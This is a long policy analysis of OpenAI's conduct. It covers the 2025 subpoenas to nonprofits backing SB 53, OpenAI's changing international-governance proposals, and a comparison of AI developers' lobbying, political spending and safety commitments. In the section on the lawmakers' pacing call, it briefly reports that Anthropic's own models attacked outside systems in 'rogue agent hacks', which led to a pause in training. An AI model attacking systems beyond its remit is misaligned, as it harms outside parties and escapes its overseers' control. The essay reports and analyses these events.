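Page said that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed anything in the Musk case. The law lets a party question any outsider who may have relevant evidence, so this doesn't make their subpoenas improper. But Kwon's main justification, that groups entering a lawsuit must expect questions, doesn't apply to them. OpenAI was relying instead on their opposition to the restructuring, which Musk also opposed. Many people opposed it for their own reasons, and Page noted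 that all the subpoenaed groups he knew of had publicly criticised Musk.

Filing an amicus brief is also a weak reason to demand a group's private files. Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case, and Page joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena her next. He added that Encode's brief already included information about who had funded it.

OpenAI had little evidence for some of its suspicions. The chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI suspected a connection with Musk, who runs Tesla. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street's old name. Judith Bell, chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before it was subpoenaed and had told them it had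 no relationship with Musk. OpenAI did not have to take the foundation's word, but an obvious next step would have been to send it a short written question.

### What the court did

The judge handling evidence disputes had at first let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempts to buy the company. In August 2025 the judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much discovery (pretrial evidence gathering) OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening". Musk's lawyers had complained of "expansive discovery", while OpenAI's replied that its requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years", according to NDTV's *Musk's lawyers ask US judge to block OpenAI*. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that on August 29 the judge postponed further discovery on the bid and on any part Meta or Zuckerberg played in it.

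Calvin took the judge's remark as a rebuke of OpenAI's behaviour in discovery generally. The remark supports the complaint that the company was asking for too much. But the judge made it in a dispute about Musk's bid, and it was not a ruling that the demands on Encode or The Midas Project were unlawful.

OpenAI apparently never asked a judge to make Encode comply. Encode objected in writing that Musk did not fund it and handed over nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. According to Kwon, Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to discuss the rest, in exchanges that were civil on both sides. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote. OpenAI seems to have let the request lapse once Encode refused, which weakens Kwon's argument that lawyers would have negotiated the broad wording down. As of late October, Johnston had not produced everything OpenAI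 asked for either. It is less clear how the other five subpoenas ended.

When Kwon defended the subpoenas, he did not say that OpenAI had found any funding from Musk, though that would have been his best argument. He said only that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. The groups that spoke to the San Francisco Standard denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Musk did give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, but the donation was public knowledge and came years before the dispute. Johnston pointed out that The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, so any money from Musk that year would have been a small sum.

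The spring 2026 trial did not settle the matter. On May 18 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). They also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff were misconduct that should count against him (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's lawyers began preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims (Swift (2026), *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

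OpenAI therefore won on a question of dates, without Encode's files. Its defense didn't require knowing who had lobbied for SB 53, although OpenAI might have wanted evidence about Musk's funding to support its counterclaims.

### What the subpoenas cost

The groups could object, as Kwon said, but they needed lawyers to do so safely. Encode found a lawyer who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Grimmelmann told Field that searching an organisation's records would be expensive and that fighting the subpoena in court would cost about as much. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. He also compared OpenAI's approach to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised his social network, X.

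After Johnston found a lawyer, he tried to buy legal insurance. Every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. A watchdog that publishes accusations against rich companies needs that cover, so the lack of it may be a more lasting burden than the paperwork.

Both men kept speaking out after the subpoenas. Calvin soon told his story to reporters, and in February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It is much harder to know how many people decided against joining a campaign, signing a letter or talking to an advocacy group because their messages might end up with OpenAI's lawyers. Nonprofit leaders were still uneasy in January 2026, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) listed the subpoenas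 among their reasons. By then the OpenAI Foundation was the largest nonprofit in the United States, which gave charities hoping for its grants another reason to be careful.

### Objections inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas within hours of Calvin's post. Speaking for himself, and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he wrote that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with what was already public. He also thought it could find many productive ways to engage on a bill like SB 53. He warned against doing things that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

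Achiam compared the episode to OpenAI's earlier threat to departing employees' shares. The company had corrected that mistake once it became public, and he thought it showed that OpenAI could lose people's trust by even seeming to target "the little guy". This time, Kwon defended the company's actions.

Helen Toner, a former board member who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of OpenAI's safety research but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch report, describes a growing divide between OpenAI's government affairs team and its researchers. One senior employee's objection is weak evidence of how his colleagues felt. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew what its lawyers were doing.

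### Suspicion, intimidation or careless lawyers

OpenAI probably suspected that Musk was funding its critics. He was suing the company, had tried to buy it and had the money to fund a campaign against it. OpenAI even investigated the name of a retired couple's property company, a sign that it took the theory seriously. But this suspicion explains only the requests about Musk. OpenAI didn't need every message about SB 53, or the name of every donor, to find out whether he was funding the critics.

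Calvin believes the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics. The timing is consistent with this, since the subpoenas arrived while legislators were debating SB 53 and two attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring. But the timing is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI had to gather evidence before the court's deadline. The choice of recipients and the requests about legislation are stronger evidence. Calvin's case would be much stronger if an internal message showed that OpenAI's policy staff had suggested those requests.

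The journalist Timothy Lee had covered similar cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He offered a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had hired lawyers who always use such tactics and had not supervised them closely. That would explain the sweeping language and why OpenAI did not pursue Encode after it refused. But Kwon could have blamed overzealous lawyers and narrowed the requests. By calling them routine instead, he made OpenAI's leadership responsible for them, whatever the lawyers had intended.

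On the procedural reading of the cooperation pledge, the subpoenas are among the worst episodes in OpenAI's record. The company promised to build a community around the problems of advanced AI, then used a private lawsuit to demand that people working on those problems reveal whom they had talked to about a law. It had better ways to pursue Musk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that Kwon asked the two states' attorneys general in April 2026 to investigate Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior". Such a request lets public officials decide whom to question and doesn't require a three-person nonprofit to find a lawyer.

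## Is a US-led coalition the global community the Charter described?

In its cooperation pledge, OpenAI did not say whether the "global community working together" would consist of governments, companies or researchers, and it did not say that any one country would lead it. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have covered developers everywhere and given an international agency real power over them. Its 2026 proposals would put the United States in charge, with much weaker powers and an unclear place for China. They fit the Charter's wording less well, though governments may be more likely to accept them.

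### The agency of 2023

On May 16, 2023, Altman asked Congress to license the most powerful AI systems. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, proposed international controls on superintelligence, meaning future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

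The agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. It might find the largest projects by tracking computing power and energy use. The three wanted it to concentrate on threats to humanity's survival and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

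"Governance of superintelligence", a 2023 OpenAI post, said that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, but admitted that OpenAI did not yet know how to organise this. It also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project for existing developers to join, or everyone could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year.

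The proposal required little of OpenAI at the time, because it held that existing systems did not need this kind of regulation. As a first step, it suggested that companies voluntarily adopt parts of the future rules, and OpenAI did some of this through its White House commitments that July and the Seoul commitments a year later. Altman also argued for global rules on his tour of foreign capitals, but neither his advocacy nor the commitments gave an international body any inspection rights.

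### The turn to "democratic AI"

By July 2024 Altman was writing about AI as a contest between political systems. In an opinion article that Fortune (2024) summarised, he warned that authoritarian governments would use AI to stay in power and threaten other countries. If they took the lead, he wrote, they could force companies to hand over users' data and could develop new cyberweapons. He called for a US-led coalition that would:

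- protect its technology well enough to stay ahead
- build far more data centres and power plants
- agree on export controls and rules for foreign investment
- create models for setting global norms, for which he cited the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system

The agency proposed in 2023 would have had power over the developers, while the coalition's main power would be to decide which other countries could buy or invest in the technology. Altman's concern was reasonable, since safety inspectors could not stop a dictatorship from using a perfectly controllable model to watch its citizens. But his second step was also what OpenAI needed for its business, and in March 2025 the company cited competition with China in arguing against American state laws.

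OpenAI then took the idea to foreign governments through OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships on AI infrastructure. In a paper on the programme's security, OpenAI offered to support countries that wanted to build on "democratic AI rails" and avoid authoritarian alternatives. It described its mission as global but said that working closely with the US government "best advances democratic AI".

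### The forum of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's plan briefly included China again. OpenAI supported a US-led governance body with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Including China would keep the two largest AI powers talking to each other.

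A month later, on June 17, Altman suggested an international forum on standards at a lunch during the G7 summit of large democracies in France, where he was the first AI executive to speak. Lehane told journalists afterwards that the countries and companies present were "coalescing" around a forum for "the different democratic countries", Semafor reported. OpenAI wanted the forum, so his account is weak evidence of what the governments thought.

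Lehane also hoped that common standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. The issue was pressing because a week earlier the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models on security grounds. Altman assured the leaders that OpenAI recognised "the sovereignty of the democratic nations in this room", but he also called OpenAI "an American company" and said US law would govern it, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

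He told them that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* reported, although in 2023 he had wanted people everywhere to decide them.

Altman published the proposal in the Financial Times on July 1. The forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others to set standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Lehane later quoted that passage. Altman wrote that the forum could govern the laboratories and "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

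Read literally, his condition would let China join if it followed the rules. But two weeks later, Lehane wrote of building a "global democratic AI stack" so that "the good guys" would have tools to defend themselves, language that China would probably not take as an offer to join.

### Standards without an inspector

In his September 9 policy post, Lehane supported compatible international approaches to measuring AI's capabilities, managing its risks, keeping it under human control, and deciding when and how development should slow or stop. The last of these is a serious subject for a company to raise, because a shared stopping rule could block its own next model. But he did not name a body that would decide when developers should stop.

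OpenAI was more specific on September 21, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It wanted to build on the AI safety institutes of ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that CAISI and national industry bodies would run the work and consult developers, academics and independent experts.

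The standards would cover three areas:

1. how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI does by itself inside a company
2. which automated research should immediately trigger human review
3. how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI ruled out using the standards as "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would choose whether to adopt them. The agency proposed in 2023 could have ordered a developer to limit a model's release, but under the September plan nobody outside the developer's own country could do so.

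The newer plan is also harder for outsiders to check. A large training run uses a lot of electricity and specialised chips, which an inspector could try to track. Research by AI agents takes place on a company's own computers, so outsiders would mostly have to rely on what the company reported. Self-improving AI may deserve this attention, since it was much closer in 2026 than in 2023. But focusing on it makes a right of inspection more important, and OpenAI had dropped that idea.

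Two days later, Altman briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report of the speech, adds that he wanted people to reject this way of thinking even when they would benefit from it.

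Altman asked for common ways to test models and assess risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted quick incident reports and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. He promised that OpenAI would slow down alone if necessary, as it had before. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for slower development. A company can release one model and still hold back a more dangerous one, so these releases don't show that the promise was empty.

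### What OpenAI did besides publishing

Altman took the idea to the G7 and the Security Council in person. Between those appearances, he said at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina that closer engagement with governments around the world would matter more as AI advanced, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Few companies get such access, and Altman used some of it to argue for limits on his own industry.

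OpenAI also supports Appia, a standards group that is trying to make safety practices compatible between companies and countries, and takes part in the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. In September it was exploring a self-regulatory body with Anthropic and Google, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). That body would begin with three American companies, so it would add little to a global community unless foreign developers joined.

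OpenAI has some formal links with China through these efforts. A Chinese developer made the same Seoul commitments, China's national standards body belongs to ISO, and China has a permanent seat on the Security Council. Through these links, OpenAI and Chinese institutions share commitments or attend the same meetings. A "community working together" would need more, such as joint research on how to test models or a direct way to warn each other about dangerous behaviour.

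In October, OpenAI said it would soon offer concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier", partly through international collaboration (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). In their November 30 statement, Altman and Brockman accepted that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security, which is the main reason the limits the two men proposed would be hard to agree on.

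### The case for starting with willing states

Several people outside OpenAI wanted a similar body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called at the G7 for a US-led standards body working closely with "the international democratic community". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created in response to the financial crisis and Carney once chaired. The board agrees on standards that national regulators apply, and OpenAI's September plan would work in much the same way.

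Supporters can argue that most frontier developers are American, so rules that Washington accepts would cover most of the danger immediately. A small coalition can also grow. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force has since admitted many more countries, including China, and can blacklist countries that ignore its standards.

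The alternative is a body open to everyone from the start, perhaps under the United Nations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in September for coordinated international action on AI risks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026)). But the day before Altman's speech, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. Voluntary technical standards under American leadership may be the most he would accept.

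But his speech also weakens OpenAI's plan, which depends on American leadership. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* says the United States must first get its "own house in order" with a national framework. Congress had not passed one by early December, so the global part of the plan has to wait for a domestic law that may take years.

### The case against a club

Altman's own examples count against a forum of democracies. He cited the IAEA, which included both the United States and the Soviet Union when it began work in 1957, while they were building up their nuclear arsenals. China likewise belongs to the Financial Stability Board. Rivals joined these bodies because each had something to fear from the other's mistakes. In *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), the technology site Gizmodo asked whether Beijing would trust Washington to define the standards.

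A US-led coalition that falls short of a global community could speed up the AI race. A country that has no part in writing the rules has little reason to slow down for them, and if it also expects export controls, it has good reason to build its own models quickly. The coalition's members would then hesitate to slow down too. OpenAI has described the Charter's promise to a safer rival as assisting others "instead of racing with them", whereas Altman's 2024 coalition was supposed to keep its lead.

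Direct talks between governments might reduce this danger. In September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed warning each other about AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the two countries were also considering a hotline. OpenAI's proposed scale for the severity of incidents could help, because both sides would need to know which incidents were serious enough to warn each other about. China could use such a scale without joining a US-led forum.

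The commercial objection is harder to answer. Brookings called the companies' G7 proposal "obviously self-serving", since one set of rules would give them one large market, but still advised governments to accept it if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the standards were enforceable. It warned that purely technical standards would offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance". The September plan includes public institutes, but it doesn't list campaign groups among those to consult, and it lets each government choose whether to enforce the standards.

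Members of Altman's forum would also be rewarded with access to the technology, which OpenAI sells. Suppose Kenya, whose safety institute is on OpenAI's list, runs public services on an American model and thinks a proposed standard is too weak. It would have to argue with the United States, which could cut off its access to the model, over a standard that the model's supplier had helped to shape.

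OpenAI could reply that this dependence already exists. Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June without any forum, and agreed rules might have given them some protection. That is a good argument for a forum that gives its other members a say in who loses access. But OpenAI has asked for American leadership and hasn't said whether the forum's decisions would bind the United States.

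## Does OpenAI's record differ from other AI developers'?

OpenAI's policy positions in 2024 and 2025 were fairly ordinary for a large AI developer. Google and Meta also fought SB 1047 and wanted the federal government to lead on AI regulation. By mid-2026 OpenAI's positions had moved much closer to those of Anthropic, the developer that has most often supported state safety laws. OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits were less ordinary, although Meta and Elon Musk have also put legal pressure on critics.

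### The same questions for six companies

Most of the rivals' positions below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which lists each company's stance on particular laws. The index leaves out Microsoft, so Microsoft's row is mostly empty. The lobbying figures cover January to March 2026. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published them using a count by Issue One.

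| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 before passage | Federal preemption | Political money | Legal action against critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, August 2024 | Sought an exemption, August 2025 | Asked for it, March 2025; since June 2026, only alongside a "comprehensive" federal law | $1m lobbying; its president and his wife gave $25m to Leading the Future, 2025 | Subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, August–October 2025 |
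| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support, 2024 | Endorsed, September 2025 | Opposed, 2025, while preferring federal rules | $1.6m lobbying; $40m to Public First Action, February and July 2026 | None known |
| Google | Opposed, 2024 | Its trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless amended, 2025 | Asked for federal leadership, 2025 | $4.1m lobbying | None known |
| Meta | Opposed, 2024 | No public stance | Asked for it, 2025 | $7.1m lobbying; $65m to two super PACs, from autumn 2025 | Enforced a non-disparagement agreement, reported July 2026 |
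| Microsoft | – | – | – | $2.6m lobbying | None known |
| xAI | Musk supported it, 2024 | No public stance | No public stance | $190,000 lobbying by X, Musk's social network | X sued nonprofit critics, from 2023 |

"None known" is a weak finding. Encode kept quiet about OpenAI's SB 53 request for two months, and a more cautious recipient might never have mentioned it.

The three known cases also differ. Meta sought to enforce an agreement that someone had signed, and X sued organisations over what they had published about it. OpenAI demanded files, including some about a bill, from groups it was not suing and had no contract with. Its conduct is therefore the most relevant of the three to the Charter's pledge to cooperate with policy institutions, though being sued by X was probably more expensive than receiving OpenAI's demands.

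### Where a ranking breaks down

xAI is the awkward case for anyone who treats support for a bill as a sign of responsibility. Musk backed SB 1047 when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, yet xAI received a failing grade in the Index, whose reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Google is also difficult to place, because much of its recent opposition has come from trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which counts Google and Meta as members, opposed Illinois's SB 315, the audit law that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. A member may disagree with its association, so this is weaker evidence of Google's position than a signed letter would be. OpenAI signed its own letter against SB 1047, which left it more open to criticism than a company that lets an association object.

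Meta has spent far more than OpenAI on state politics. It put $65 million into two super PACs to help elect tech-friendly state candidates, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Tax filings obtained by Politico show $45 million of this went to one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, in late September 2025 (TechStory). Meta's public policy chief, Brian Rice, called the project a response to a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" (Quartz).

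The source of that money is clear, but OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is less so. OpenAI says its president is involved with the group in a private capacity, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, write that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, helped to found it. If so, OpenAI's statement that it doesn't direct the group may still be true, but it omits Lehane's role, which a legislator would want to know about.

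### Anthropic's course

Anthropic first asked for a weaker SB 1047, and Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, partly at the company's suggestion. Amodei then cautiously supported the bill, judging that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Anthropic, like OpenAI in Brussels, asked for lighter duties. It suggested changes that Wiener could adopt, then supported the softened bill, whereas OpenAI opposed that bill outright and proposed no amendments.

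Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, a few days before the final votes and after Wiener had already made cuts that weakened the bill. Anthropic made nearly the same complaint as OpenAI, saying that the federal government was a better place for frontier safety rules than "a patchwork of state regulations". But it concluded that California should act anyway, while OpenAI wanted the state to exempt companies like itself.

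On preemption, Amodei argued in 2025 that states should keep the authority to set safety and transparency standards. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) went further, calling for civil penalties, independent evaluation and a way for governments to "slow or block" the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has asked for mandatory testing and audits, but in September it ruled out using its proposed international standards for licensing or prerelease approval.

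Bills in Congress may soon test both companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills under consideration in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act. None would preempt stronger state laws, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. OpenAI has engaged with such efforts before. In September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) called it the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. It is less clear whether OpenAI would support a federal law that lets states go further.

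Anthropic's political money deserves the same scrutiny as Brockman's. The company has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose founders include Brad Carson, the critic of federal preemption. Anthropic says the gifts are for public education and policy work and can't be used to influence elections. Yet a week after the first gift, a political committee in the same network spent $450,000 supporting Alex Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The group may have followed Anthropic's restriction, but with $20 million for education, it can spend its other donors' money on elections. Those donors are not public, according to Citation Needed.

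Amodei also personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI regulation (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*), and in April 2026 Anthropic set up an employee-funded PAC. In October the Public First network gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener. Spending that rewards the sponsors of safety bills is less likely to scare legislators off the subject than spending that punishes them, but it could still make a sponsor reluctant to write a bill that Anthropic dislikes.

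Critics say that Anthropic, too, wants rules that suit it. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has argued that some large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to obtain regulation that locks out smaller competitors. Mensch is himself a competitor, and his company came last in the Index, but the charge has some support:

- Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Both would hold back Chinese developers who sell cheaper models. Amodei gives security reasons and says Anthropic has never asked for a ban on models that anyone can download, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts.
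- Anthropic negotiated its way out of California's chatbot law for children because it doesn't allow users under 18, Forlini reported. That is reasonable if it can reliably tell who is under 18.
- In February 2026, the month of its first gift, Anthropic replaced binding safety commitments of its own with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Self-interest explains the first two well. It explains less well why Anthropic would ask for governments to have the power to block model releases, since some of the models they would be most likely to block are Anthropic's own.

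### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers for its summer 2026 edition. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0). OpenAI got a C (2.28), down from a C+ six months earlier, and Google DeepMind also got a C (2.01). Meta got a D+ and xAI an F. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers. These grades broadly agree with the White House scorecard, on which OpenAI narrowly beat Anthropic, though companies that publish a lot score better on both.

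OpenAI had subpoenaed both the institute and Encode, whose founder, Sneha Revanur, was one of the seven graders. The institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest, but that is hard to reconcile with her place on the panel. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't calculate what OpenAI would have scored without hers. OpenAI's second place out of nine doesn't suggest retaliation, but a cautious reader would put little weight on the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

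The Index is also a coarse measure of lobbying, which is one of ten indicators in one area. The written advice is more useful. The institute told OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic, to "align public-policy positions with stated safety commitments". It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, the day OpenAI published its new policy agenda, so the advice does not account for most of OpenAI's later requests for regulation.

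### The lawmakers' call to slow down

On September 3, 2026, five legislators behind the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called on all frontier laboratories to "immediately establish" a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework without waiting for government (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). The laboratories would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties could verify their compliance. It would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

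Wiener was among the five. His California State Senate press release, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, linked the call to new details of the Hugging Face attack. The legislators insisted that the framework would not replace laws. They did not propose a way to measure the pace or a penalty for exceeding it.

No company is known to have answered them directly, but each company's statements and actions around that time give a rough idea of its position.

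Anthropic came closest. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported the day before the call that the company had already paused some training after its own models attacked outside systems. On September 12, Amodei proposed three steps: companies would bring in outside evaluators, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Altman and Musk backed him.

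OpenAI had supported the general idea since July, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned Washington for an international way to slow development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI was holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google, and in November it invited outside assessors, much as Amodei had suggested. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier said he would support a pause.

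Meta's Mark Zuckerberg took the opposite view in July and argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", Semafor reported. Meta later signed the White House accord, but the accord covers internal controls and does not limit pace. Microsoft did not sign it, and its view of the lawmakers' proposal is unknown.

Before the legislators wrote, the Index had identified the main obstacle, which was that each company would support a pause only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. The legislators wanted the companies to negotiate these terms, but by early December the companies had announced no joint agreement limiting their pace.

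### Should the Charter raise the standard?

The case for judging OpenAI more strictly than Meta or Google is that it invited a stricter standard. OpenAI presented the Charter to Congress as a public commitment, and two attorneys general later wrote it into the terms of the restructuring. People joined OpenAI, and officials trusted it, partly because it said it was different. Having benefited from that claim, it can't fairly ask to be held to the same standard as companies that made no such promise.

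One argument against holding OpenAI to a stricter standard is that the danger from a model doesn't depend on what its maker promised. If Meta helps defeat a sound audit rule, the public loses as much as if OpenAI had done it. A stricter standard would also excuse less forthcoming rivals and discourage start-ups from publishing charters. It might also be self-defeating. OpenAI argued in 2018 that it had to stay at the front of the field to have any influence on safety, and a company that alone accepts expensive restraints may fall behind less careful rivals.

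This second argument is persuasive for burdensome rules, which OpenAI can reasonably want its competitors to follow too. It is much weaker for honesty with officials and leaving critics alone, which put a company at little disadvantage in any race. OpenAI should be held to its Charter on those matters, and evidence that another company had sent worse subpoenas would not justify OpenAI's. By the same reasoning, Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on its safety commitments, should expect harsher criticism than Meta when it withdraws one.
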